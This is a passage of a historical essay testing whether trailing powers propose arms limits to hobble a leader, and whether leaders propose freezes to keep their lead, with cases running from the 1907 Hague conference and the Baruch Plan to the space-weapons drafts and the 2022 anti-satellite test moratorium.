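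So the view also predicts which limits trailing powers will support. They should propose bans on what the leader is about to build and reject limits on what they are building themselves.

Like the American officials, Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, apparently believed that the side that is behind should be the one to ask. Trachtenberg quotes him as saying in April 2025 that Russia had everything it needed. If the Americans felt that their nuclear arsenal was outdated next to Russia's upgraded weapons, Lavrov added, they were the ones who should be interested in correcting the discrepancy.

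Dodge argues that adversaries build weapons with minimal regard for what the United States does, but also that they work hard to stop particular American programs. These claims are in some tension. If an American weapon worries a rival enough to shape its diplomacy, we would expect it to shape the rival's weapons programs too, a drawback of pressing on that Dodge mostly leaves out. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* objects to the paradox on different grounds, arguing that restraint can help create better political relations and need not wait for them. Whether a particular offer was worth taking still depends on its terms and on what the proposer wanted.

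### The bomb in 1946

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, a clearer lead than in any later case. That month both governments made proposals to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Both proposals went further than a freeze, because they would have abolished existing bombs as well as stopping production.

The United States made its proposal first, on 14 June, when Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as his representative, presented the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mining. The authority would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Any country that broke the rules would be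 sure to face punishment, and none of the five great powers could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

The Soviet Union cared most about the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after an adequate system of control was operating. It would also hand over its technical knowledge in stages. Until the last stages, then, the Americans would keep the bomb while other countries opened their mines and laboratories. Baruch gave the reason openly, saying that a country asked to give up "any winning weapons" needed more than words to reassure it.

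Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with the opposite sequence. Gromyko's (1946) *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* would have banned making or using atomic bombs. States would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish their own violators. One committee would then consider how to share scientific information, and another how to ensure compliance. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told the commission's control committee that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

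American officials interpreted the offer much as this view suggests. Walter Bedell Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called it a "thoroughly disingenuous proposition" meant to seize moral leadership and distract from inspection. President Truman, quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm against the United States. But a State Department office disagreed with Smith. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, reported its opinion that the Soviet Union had not seized the moral leadership and that inspection was probably not yet the basic issue.

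Soviet papers published since then suggest that Smith was right about the motive. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* presents cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from the autumn of 1946. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb, and he wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly in the meantime. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it didn't include international control. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking it for that reason, and he proposed adding a call for inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later.

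The Soviet government seems to have changed its offer in response to criticism at the United Nations, and to have thought an agreement unlikely. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

But an insincere offer is not necessarily a sign of weakness. In April 1946 Smith had written that the Soviets, though behind, were probably confident they could wait until they had built atomic weapons by their own efforts. They tested a bomb in August 1949. American forecasts had varied widely. Two of the government's leading scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, thought the Soviet Union would need three to four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought 20. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* (1946) estimated five to seven years for a great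 power with foreign help in getting specialized equipment, and 15 to 20 without it. Anyone who accepted Groves's forecast had far more reason to rely on the American lead than anyone who accepted Bush and Conant's.

The main objection to the view is that a self-interested offer can still benefit both sides. The Joint Chiefs made much of this case themselves when they wrote that atomic weapons were most effective against advanced countries with centralized industries, such as the United States. They also wrote that American preeminence "will wane with the passage of time." A reliable ban would therefore have protected the country that was ahead, even if Stalin proposed it to weaken the Americans.

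Those who hold this view reply that the leader gives up more, and in this case they have a strong argument. Under Gromyko's terms the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, while the Soviet Union would have promised to end a secret program that nobody could inspect. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, adds that American conventional forces were demobilizing quickly while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe, so Washington saw the bomb as a counterweight. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, advised Baruch against any treaty limiting production until negotiators had developed inspection methods, tested them and found them effective.

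The imbalance came mainly from the lack of inspection, however, and would have been much smaller in a ban that both sides could verify. But the Joint Chiefs doubted that any inspection system would be good enough, so such a ban may not have been possible. To find out how serious Moscow was, Smith suggested that the United States offer to discuss all weapons, provided that the talks led to unhampered inspection of military establishments and factories. If the Soviets refused, they would show that they were not serious. Smith admitted that he could not judge how the American public would react.

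The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman called the vote a tribute to the plan's fairness in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, but the vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. Molotov had already denounced the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. According to United Nations records, a speaker in the Security Council made the same charge and called the aim an illusion because no country could keep such a monopoly indefinitely.

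The United States was probably right to refuse Gromyko's version, because Stalin seems to have had no intention of honoring it. For the same reason, a more generous American plan probably would not have succeeded.

### Weapons in space, 1981 to 1986

A Soviet proposal from 1981 fits this view very well. In August of that year, four months after the first flight of the American space shuttle, the Soviet Union sent the United Nations a draft treaty banning weapons of any kind in orbit. The draft specifically covered reusable crewed spacecraft, which at the time meant the shuttle. It let states possess ground-launched anti-satellite weapons, and only the Soviet Union had such a system in service.

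The wider treaty that Moscow proposed in August 1983 doesn't fit this view as neatly. States would have stopped testing anti-satellite weapons and destroyed the ones they had, so the Soviet Union would have given up a working system, while the United States would have given up one still in development. Moscow also declared a moratorium on its own tests.

The 1983 offer continued earlier Soviet efforts to ban space weapons, and also responded to a campaign by scientists in several countries against anti-satellite systems. It was probably not a reaction to President Reagan's speech five months earlier, which announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". The program was to develop defenses, some of them in space, against Soviet ballistic missiles. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which uses the papers of a senior Soviet defense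 official, Vitalii Kataev, finds that Soviet leaders at the time of the offer did not yet appreciate the program's scale.

The Reagan administration turned the proposal down. In March 1984 the president told Congress that he had found no further limits on anti-satellite weapons that would be verifiable and in the American interest. But at the end of 1985 Congress barred tests of the new American anti-satellite missile against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Part of the Soviet offer thus took effect without a treaty. The offer was self-interested, but this part of it probably also benefited the leader, the United States, whose forces relied heavily on satellites.

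The Soviet Union had a missile defense system around Moscow, and the United States had none in operation. But the United States was ahead in the space-based technologies that the Soviets wanted to restrict, although neither country had anything close to a working space-based defense. A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other directed-energy weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

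While Soviet diplomats pressed for a ban, Soviet industry worked on similar weapons. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programs, one for ground-based missile defenses and one for space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The programs were meant to provide, by 1995, the technical basis for a multilayered defense in case one became necessary. Podvig shows that many of the projects predated SDI. Work on the Skif space laser, for instance, began in 1976. Critics could fairly have called the Soviet offers hypocritical, but the programs were also a hedge in case the offers failed, and a government that sincerely wanted a ban might have done the same.

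The most serious offer came at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union halve their strategic nuclear forces in five years, and he and Ronald Reagan went on to discuss eliminating them within ten. In return, Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine research and testing of space-based defenses to the laboratory. Reagan accepted a ten-year commitment but not the restriction to laboratories, and the summit ended without an agreement.

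Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense in the American delegation and one of the administration's strongest critics of arms control, later said he had told Reagan that the laboratory restriction would kill SDI. Other officials believed the Soviets were willing to offer such deep cuts because they feared a contest in which the United States had the advantage. Some Russians have since agreed. Genrikh Trofimenko, a Russian specialist on international security, claimed that 99 percent of Russians thought Reagan's insistence on SDI had won the Cold War.

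The declassified papers support part of this reading. Shortly before the summit, Gorbachev told his advisers that if they did not compromise, the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race and lose it, because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote this down, and his notes are direct evidence that Gorbachev knew he was making the offer from weakness.

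But Podvig argues that SDI did not drive Soviet policy the way Reagan's supporters suppose. When arms talks resumed in 1985, Moscow wanted limits on defenses mainly because it thought missile cuts would be unsafe without them. If stopping SDI had been its highest priority, it would presumably have made concessions on missiles to stop it, and at first it made almost none. The Soviet Union was weak in the technology SDI required but strong in missiles, so it put money into missiles that could get through SDI, which was cheaper than copying it. Podvig (2013) notes that it started several projects of this kind in the mid-1980s.

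At first glance, Reagan seems to have lost little by refusing to limit SDI. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on those limits, and the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. War on the Rocks attributes that treaty, and the basic formula for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, to Reagan's ambition, the bureaucratic skill of his adviser Paul Nitze, and Gorbachev's wish to reduce or abolish nuclear weapons. On this evidence, the leading power got much of what the other side had offered without accepting limits on SDI.

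However, confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years would probably have delayed very little. The program cost about $30 billion over a decade and, as Podvig points out, never produced anything resembling a workable defense. In exchange for the limit, the United States might have had large cuts in strategic missiles several years sooner. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, describes the summit in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* as a story of missed opportunities and misunderstandings.

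The grander bargain, abolition, might still not have held. The documents that Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) published in *The Reykjavik File* show how close the leaders came to agreeing on it, but the History News Network's *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit* reports that it would have needed "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had yet developed. The more modest trade, halving strategic forces in return for confining SDI research to the laboratory for ten years, looks better for the United States in hindsight than it did to Reagan, who did not know that SDI would fail. He valued SDI by what he hoped it would become, a common difficulty for a leader judging such an offer.

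### Information weapons, 1998

In September 1998, about five weeks after Russia defaulted on its domestic debt, its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the United Nations secretary-general about a new kind of arms race. He warned that attacks on a country's information systems could be as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. His enclosed draft resolution asked governments, among other things, for their views on an international legal regime to ban the development, production and use of particularly dangerous information weapons.

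The United States was far ahead in computing and had the world's largest technology industry, and its armed forces were writing doctrine for information operations. It was also the most exposed country, because so much of its economy and government ran on networks. By 1998 American investigators were already examining a long series of intrusions into military and research computers, which they traced to Russia. Russia was behind in technology, but it could clearly use this weapon.

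The General Assembly adopted a milder resolution in December without a vote. It invited governments to send in their views on information security, and did not mention information weapons or a ban. In its reply the following year, the United States said it was premature to draw up overarching principles on the subject. The Defense Department's lawyers agreed, and thought governments would do better to help each other against criminals and terrorists. From 2005 to 2008 the United States voted against Russia's annual resolution, and at first it was the only country to do so.

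American officials suspected that Russia wanted to restrict a field in which it could not compete. They also worried that a treaty might give governments a legal reason to suppress foreign news and criticism, because Russian officials used the term "information weapon" for content as well as code. An agreement that Russia signed in 2009 with China and four Central Asian states supported this second concern, since it listed as a threat the spread of information harmful to a country's political and social systems.

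No internal Russian papers comparable to Stalin's cables have come out, so Russia's motive can only be inferred. Both suspicions are plausible, but a government that wants to control what its citizens read would want such a treaty whether it was behind or ahead. Russia kept proposing rules long after it had become one of the most capable states in this field, which suggests that rank was only part of the explanation.

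A ban on development would have been nearly impossible to verify, because code is easy to hide and the same tools are useful for defense. The argument that the leader gives up more therefore applies here for the same reason as in 1946. Refusal also left the United States free to develop such tools. It is widely reported to have worked with Israel on Stuxnet, the malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

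The United States could still hold talks without accepting a ban, however. The Obama administration dropped the American opposition in 2009, and in 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary rules, including one against damaging each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Anyone who shares Dodge's view of how authoritarian states treat their commitments could cite this case. The attack also makes it hard to believe that a stricter agreement in 1998 would have protected the United States for long.

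### The 2008 draft treaty on weapons in space

On 12 February 2008 Lavrov presented a draft treaty, written by Russia and China, to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Parties would promise not to place weapons in orbit or on celestial bodies, and not to use or threaten force against objects in space. As in 1981, states could still develop and store anti-satellite weapons on the ground. The draft had no verification system, which the sponsors left to a possible later protocol.

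The United States operated roughly half of the world's working satellites and was the country most likely to base missile defenses in space, although it had not deployed any there. The draft would not have banned ground-launched missiles like the one China used in January 2007 to destroy one of its own old weather satellites, which left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States had a similar capability, and shot down a failing spy satellite with a ship-launched missile eight days after Lavrov's speech.

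The Bush administration had declared in 2006 that it would oppose new legal restrictions on American access to or use of space. In August 2008 it told the conference that the draft could not be verified and did not limit ground-based weapons. Russia and China submitted a revised version in 2014 with the same two gaps, and the Obama administration called it fundamentally flawed. The conference, which works by consensus, has not adopted either version.

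American officials became blunter about the motive. In April 2020, after a Russian anti-satellite test, General John Raymond, the head of US Space Command, called Russia's support for space arms control hypocritical. He said Russia designed its proposals to restrict the United States while carrying on with its own weapons.

The two sponsors' later behavior gives Raymond's reading considerable support. In 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The next year the United States gave up destructive tests of missiles against satellites and asked others to do the same. When the General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, Russia and China voted against it, objecting that it left out weapons based in space. The United States had complained that the Russian and Chinese draft left out weapons based on the ground, and each side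 was offering to limit the weapons it least minded giving up.

In 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The American government had said Russia was developing a satellite to carry one. Russia argued that the council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. The treaty Russia had proposed in 2008 would also have banned nuclear weapons in orbit, so Russia had either changed its mind about what it could gain in orbit or never expected the treaty to bind it.

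It is unclear whether accepting the 2008 draft would have harmed the United States. The country deployed no weapons in orbit for the next 17 years, so the ban would have had little practical effect in that time, but it would have removed the option to deploy them. In 2025 President Trump ordered work on the missile defense system now called Golden Dome, including interceptors in space, which Trachtenberg considers long overdue. The value of having kept the option depends on whether those interceptors work or fail as SDI did.

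## The view that leading powers propose freezes to keep their lead

A freeze preserves the ratio of forces on the day it starts, so it would seem to benefit the leading side most. German admirals and newspapers made this complaint about Britain before 1914, Molotov made it about the Baruch Plan in 1946, and Soviet negotiators made it about an American offer in 1964. Chinese commentators now make it about American calls to slow AI.

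Suppose one navy has 30 battleships and builds two a year, while its rival has 15 and builds five. In five years they will be level at 40 each. If both stop building now, the first navy keeps twice as many ships as the second for as long as the agreement lasts, and saves the cost of ten more. But if the first navy builds six a year and the second only two, its margin will grow from 15 ships to 35 in five years, and a freeze would prevent that gain. A leader that expects its lead to grow has no reason to offer a freeze, except perhaps to save money. The view is most plausible for leaders that see their lead shrinking, so testing it requires finding out how they expected their lead to change.

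The rival's ambitions also affect whether it will accept a freeze. The Spectator (1907), a British weekly, pointed out in June that schemes for cutting every army and navy in proportion "assume that every nation in Europe is content with the status quo". A freeze stops a state that plans to rise from doing so, even if it keeps every ship it has. Such a state can therefore be expected to refuse until it has caught up, and then to become much more interested.

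### Britain at the Hague Conference of 1907

In 1899 Britain received the Tsar's proposal for a freeze coolly, although its navy was far larger than any other. By 1906, after Germany had started to build a serious battle fleet, Britain was asking for limits itself. Grand Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy secretary, later recalled that the English had at first not taken his program seriously and were convinced that Germany could not build a first-class fleet on its limited budget (Tirpitz 1920, *England and the German Fleet*).

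A halt to new construction in the summer of 1907 would have suited Britain almost perfectly, because it was ahead in building a new kind of warship. In February 1906 it had launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than existing battleships and carried many more heavy guns. Older battleships, of which Britain had by far the most, were now worth less. In May the Reichstag voted money for Germany to build its own large battleships and six more big cruisers. When the second Hague conference opened on 15 June 1907, Britain had the only dreadnought in service and six more ships of the new kind under construction, three battleships and three battle cruisers. Germany laid down its first on 22 July, while the delegates were meeting.

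A new Liberal government under Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman had also taken office in December 1905, and many Liberals wanted to spend less on arms and more on social purposes. British military spending had risen from £35.6 million in 1896 to £66.3 million in 1906, according to figures Brzeziński takes from a House of Lords debate. In July 1906 the cabinet cut the previous government's plan for three battleships a year. It would order two in the next program, and a third only if the conference failed. That month it also asked Russia, which was organizing the conference, to put arms limits on the agenda.

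Campbell-Bannerman made his case publicly on 2 March 1907 in the first issue of the Nation, a Liberal weekly. He wrote that the powers had called the first conference to discuss limiting armaments, and that the burden had since grown while their disagreements had diminished, according to the cabled summary in *Hague Conference* (Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive). He added that nobody had ever suggested that the 1899 discussion did any harm. *Premier Favors Limiting Armaments by Great World Powers* (Utah Digital Newspapers) reports him as arguing that opponents should have to show what had changed.

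He then addressed the objection that Britain was asking others to stop while it was ahead. He believed the whole world recognized British naval power as "non-aggressive", with no designs on other countries' independence, trade or legitimate development. Other naval powers, he wrote, would therefore not see Britain's position as a bar to a halt or a temporary truce.

Te Aroha News' *Sir Campbell-Bannerman and Armament Limitation* (1907) reported that German newspapers received the prime minister's article in a "suspicious and hostile tone". By the end of April, according to another paper in Papers Past, leading German politicians were accusing him of plotting Germany's ruin under the pretext of reducing armaments. Campbell-Bannerman had addressed British intentions, but the Germans were worried about British capabilities. Germany's colonies and growing overseas trade depended on sea routes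 that Britain could close. A promise that Britain meant no harm would not change that, and a freeze would make it harder for Germany to escape this dependence.

Kaiser Wilhelm II told the British ambassador in August 1906 that limits on the German army or navy were out of the question. He said his fleet threatened nobody and existed to protect German territory and commerce. German diplomats regarded the British plan as a brazen attempt to preserve the naval status quo. The British Admiralty made this easy to believe by defending its smaller building program with the boast that Britain had never been so dominant at sea. According to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907), the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the Reichstag on 30 April 1907 that the three governments raising the subject, Britain, the United States and Spain, meant well. He added that his own government had looked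 for a workable formula and had not found one.

Brzeziński concludes that Britain proposed limits only to make Germany reduce its navy. He notes that the British government did not mind Russia, a potential ally, replacing the ships it had lost to Japan. That exception looks like an attempt to hold down one rival, but we would also expect it from a government that wanted to save money, since Russian ships were not driving up British spending. We therefore can't tell from it which motive mattered more. The contrast with 1899 has the same problem, because Britain had since acquired both a rival and a more frugal government.

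France, Britain's friend, also disliked the idea. Its navy minister, Gaston Thomson, said that France could not risk losing its place as the world's second naval power, even for a few hours. France was behind Britain but ahead of Germany, so a freeze would have protected its position too, but Thomson apparently doubted that it would.

By the time the conference met, Britain had given up on anything concrete and wanted only to renew the 1899 wish for further study. Russia, which chaired the conference, had agreed that the president would announce a break if a real debate started, so that the German and Austro-Hungarian delegates could leave. They also had the British remove a phrase calling the matter more urgent than ever. On 17 August Sir Edward Fry, the chief British delegate, told the conference that European military spending had risen from £251 million in 1898 to £320 million in 1906.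 He offered to exchange building plans and costs each year with any government that would do the same. The delegates then declared it "highly desirable that the Governments should resume the serious study" of the question, as printed in The New Age's *The Outlook* (1907). The whole discussion took 25 minutes, and Britain later ordered its third battleship.

In October 1907, The Spectator's *The Hague Conference of the Future* said that Campbell-Bannerman had been wrong and that "our position on the sea is a bar to any and every proposal". It also expressed some gratitude to the Germans for their frankness.

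### Churchill's naval holiday

Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 modern battleships and battle cruisers, and Germany launched 17. Germany's naval budget nearly doubled and Britain's rose by more than 40 percent, according to Maurer (2014). Winston Churchill, who had taken charge of the Admiralty in October 1911, told Parliament in March 1912 that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing program. He also said that if Germany skipped a year of shipbuilding, Britain would skip it too, with no treaty or bargaining. This offer became known as the naval holiday, and Churchill made it three times.

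| Date of offer | Germany would drop | Britain would drop | German response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 1912 | 3 ships | 5 ships | No official answer |
| 26 March 1913 | 2 ships | 4 ships | The chancellor says he is waiting for formal proposals |
| 18 October 1913 | 2 ships | 4 ships | Tirpitz rejects it in February 1914 |

Judging by the numbers, the offers don't look like a trick. If we count only ships launched since 1908, Britain had 1.71 for every German one. If both sides had built the eight ships at stake in the first offer, the ratio would have been 1.70. In the two later offers, Britain would have given up twice as many ships as Germany, slightly more than its share. Churchill said Britain would save £12 million over three years and Germany £6 million.

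But Britain was keeping that ratio only by promising to outbuild Germany every year, whatever the cost. The holiday would have given Britain the same lead at no cost. This was Germany's main objection, and several more specific ones followed from it.

One reason for Germany to reject a pause was that its fleet was still too small to serve its purpose. Tirpitz wanted a fleet large enough that Britain could not fight it without taking losses that would expose it to other naval powers. This did not require matching the Royal Navy ship for ship, and he hoped it would make British governments more accommodating. A pause would have left Germany with the bill for an expensive navy but without the influence it was meant to buy. Churchill had also said in a speech in February 1912 that the British fleet was a necessity while the German one was "more in the nature of a luxury". The distinction had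 some basis, since Britain was an island that imported much of its food and Germany had the strongest army in Europe. To Germans, though, it sounded as if Britain was claiming the right to rank other countries' needs.

The German program was also unusually vulnerable to interruption. A series of navy laws fixed the size of the fleet and the age at which each ship had to be replaced, so the Reichstag could not easily reopen the question every year. If Germany skipped one year's ships, members might well ask why they should pay for the next year's. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had been the largest party since the elections of January 1912. Tirpitz complained in 1913 that with taxes rising and the public wanting an understanding with England, the mood in the Reichstag was "not now so unfavorable" to a holiday. He could lose his fleet through a temporary pause even if Britain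 kept to the agreement.

Berlin newspapers claimed in March 1913 that British shipyards had fallen behind with their orders and wanted time to catch up, while German yards were short of work and would have to close during a naval holiday (Auckland Star, *Holiday Proposal*, 1913). Yards that closed would lose skilled workers and could not quickly reopen, so a pause of equal length might have hurt Germany more. The German press also objected that a holiday would cause a crisis in both countries' shipbuilding industries (Taranaki Daily News, 1913), which makes the proposal seem less like a British plot.

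The German government also wanted a political understanding in return, ideally a promise that Britain, by now aligned with France and Russia, would stay neutral in a European war. Churchill wasn't offering one. The fleet was the main thing Germany had to trade, and a holiday would have taken that away while leaving Britain free to join Germany's enemies with its supremacy at sea intact. The Kaiser sent Churchill a polite message that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In private he was angrier, writing in February 1914 that England was protesting against "my right to decide on the sea power required by Germany".

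In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones, which Churchill had mentioned the year before and which would have left Germany well behind. Unwillingness to be second therefore does not fully explain Germany's refusal. Tirpitz and the Kaiser would not accept an arrangement in which Britain could keep proposing further pauses and every refusal made Germany look like the aggressor. Sir Edward Goschen, the British ambassador in Berlin, thought this was the real reason they disliked the plan. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who had succeeded Bülow as chancellor and wanted to spend less on the fleet, was milder in public. In April 1913, according to Papers Past's *Britain and Germany*, he said that experts saw obstacles but that the mere possibility of such a proposal was a great step forward.

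Some Germans instead thought Britain was struggling to keep up. After Churchill's third offer, in October 1913, the conservative Kreuz-Zeitung, in a report preserved by Papers Past, said that Churchill must be convinced that England could not match Germany's normal rate of building, and that Germany would pay double for its battleships if necessary. German critics therefore saw the offer both as an attempt to protect Britain's lead and as a sign that Britain wanted relief from the race. The two readings are compatible if Britain led in ships but was losing the will to pay for them.

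Two of Churchill's three offers of a freeze came when Britain's lead looked rather more secure than before, which fits badly with the idea that leaders propose freezes as their lead slips away. British naval spending had risen by over £18 million under the Liberals, and David Lloyd George, the finance minister, called arms competition "organised insanity". He pressed Churchill hard for cuts in the winter of 1913 to 1914, but the government always found the money. *Britannia Victorious?* (Seligmann, 2024) describes how the British naval attaché in Berlin thought that after 1912 Britain's evident resolve was discrediting the Germans who wanted a still larger fleet.

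Party politics better explains why Churchill kept repeating the proposal. Many Liberals would vote for new battleships only if they believed that the government had tried to avoid building them. Lord Esher, a well-connected courtier, thought that Churchill was "playing to the radical gallery" and could not possibly expect a favorable reply. In May 1914 Churchill admitted to his colleagues that he did not expect an agreement, and pointed to the strong feeling against naval spending and the difficulties he faced. Still, the proposal seems to have been more than a gesture. He had written privately of "a profound British interest to procure a halt", and he wanted to go to Kiel that summer to discuss the holiday with Tirpitz in person, along with limits on the size of ships, mutual inspections and a thinning out of the fleets in home waters.

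Most British officials disliked the idea of a holiday, which we would not expect if it so clearly served Britain. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office thought that any negotiation with "so unscrupulous an adversary" was highly dangerous. Goschen believed that a determined building program would impress Germany more than an offer would, and King George V wanted Churchill to drop the subject. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, stopped the trip to Kiel and suggested talks between naval attachés before the war began that August.

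### Johnson's freeze proposal of 1964

President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear forces when American superiority in them was close to its peak. By the end of 1964 the United States had roughly 830 intercontinental missiles, 420 submarine-launched missiles and 630 long-range bombers. The Soviet Union had about 200, 120 and 190, so the Americans led by nearly four to one overall.

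Johnson sent his proposal on 21 January 1964 to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, then the main forum for arms talks. He suggested that the two countries explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their strategic offensive and defensive delivery vehicles, which covered missiles, bombers and missile defenses.

Officials at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency first wanted to offer a 30 percent cut in delivery vehicles, according to the agency's once-confidential history of the Johnson years. They failed to win approval, and the freeze emerged from the discussion. The United States would also have kept its four-to-one ratio under equal percentage cuts, but it would have had to destroy weapons.

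The officials who drafted the freeze deliberately left room for the multilateral force, a planned fleet of NATO ships that would carry nuclear missiles and be crewed by several nations. Washington still wanted to build it, and the officials expected the freeze to take three or four years to negotiate, by which time the fleet might already exist. In June 1964 senior officials still had not settled how far to limit research and prototype testing, or which missile defenses to include, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Actions*.

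Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, and his colleagues attacked the proposal for allowing the multilateral force, leaving out shorter-range missiles and not destroying a single weapon. When the Americans presented their verification plan in August, the Soviets said that it required too much inspection, though they would not have had to reveal how many missiles they had. The larger objection behind these, recorded by the National Academies, was that a freeze would hold the Soviet Union in strategic inferiority. The American agency likewise wrote in its own history that Moscow would not accept measures "which preserved U.S. nuclear superiority".

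Tsarapkin did hint in private that some agreement might be possible if the Americans dropped their demand for inspections. If he was serious, being behind did not completely rule out Soviet acceptance of a freeze. But he made no counterproposal, and the hint did not commit him to anything.

The Soviet Union's rival plan shows its preferences more clearly. Like the American proposal, it suited the rank of the government that made it. Under Andrei Gromyko's "nuclear umbrella", both countries would have scrapped nearly all their delivery vehicles at the start of general disarmament and kept a small number, perhaps fewer than 100 each, until the end. This would have eliminated the American advantage almost at once, and the United States rejected it partly for that reason.

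It is much less clear whether Washington acted because it feared losing its lead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did raise this concern about a companion proposal to halt production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. Soviet stocks were still far smaller, but the Chiefs warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a halt might eventually stop favoring the United States. However, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said publicly in April 1965 that the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in missile numbers and were not trying to catch up. If he already believed this a year earlier, he did not see the missile freeze as a way to preserve a shrinking lead.

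The United States had other motives. Johnson was cutting the defense budget and had just announced a 25 percent reduction in the production of enriched uranium. His officials also wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and thought they would be reluctant to renounce it if the superpowers accepted no limits. Perhaps most important, the United States had nearly finished its planned build-up. It stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967 without any agreement. A freeze in 1964 would have made it give up some of these missiles, but the Soviet Union would have had to give up an entire build-up that was just beginning.

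McNamara was wrong about Soviet plans. In 1967 alone the Soviet Union more than doubled its land-based intercontinental missiles, to over 700, as the ABC broadcast *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* reported in July 1968. The broadcast linked Moscow's belief that it had reached parity with its new willingness to talk. The American position had also softened. A document published by the National Security Archive describes Washington's aim in 1967 and 1968 as a "leveling-off" of missile launchers rather than an outright freeze. In 1972 the two countries froze their launchers for five years. By then the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based missiles built or under construction, so it accepted much the same kind of limit it had refused when it was far behind.

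The roles had reversed by May 1982, when the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called for a freeze as soon as new talks began. This time the Reagan administration objected that a freeze would lock the United States into inferiority.

### The American moratorium on anti-satellite tests

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth and smash into a satellite. Unlike the three earlier offers, the pledge took effect at once and did not depend on anyone else. Harris called on other nations to make the same commitment, and the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) argued that doing so would benefit all of them.

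The immediate cause was a Russian anti-satellite test five months earlier, whose debris threatened other countries' satellites, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *U.S. To Abstain From ASAT Tests In Call For Space Norms* (2022). The United States had the most to lose from debris because it had some 3,400 of the roughly 5,500 satellites working that spring, many of them owned by SpaceX. China had about 540 and Russia about 170.

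The United States had no clear lead in anti-satellite missiles to preserve. *U.S. commits to ending anti-satellite missile testing, calls for global agreement* (Sheetz, 2022) noted that four countries had destroyed their own satellites in tests: the United States, Russia, China and India. If we measure rank by what the offer limited, the proposal came from one of several equals. It looks like a leader's proposal only if we count satellites, which the United States was trying to make safer.

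The US pledge can still be read as an attempt to lock in a lead. The United States had hit satellites in 1985 and 2008 and had little to learn from doing it again. It could also keep testing the same interceptors against missiles or empty points in space. A country that had never destroyed a satellite would give up the chance to prove it could. India, which had not done so until 2019, abstained when the United Nations voted on the idea in December 2022. Harris was also open about wanting to influence future rules. "We must write the new rules of the road," she said in remarks quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *VP Harris Pledges No U.S. Destructive ASAT Tests*. Asia Times (2022) likewise read the announcement as an attempt to shape norms in a contested domain.

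This argument does not explain why Russia and China voted no, because both had already carried out successful tests and would have kept the same knowledge as the Americans. They objected mainly to what the moratorium left unrestricted. Their diplomats complained that it covered only testing, so a country could still develop, produce and use such missiles. Their other objection, about weapons based in space, concerned American strength, since they expected the United States to be the first to put missile interceptors in orbit.

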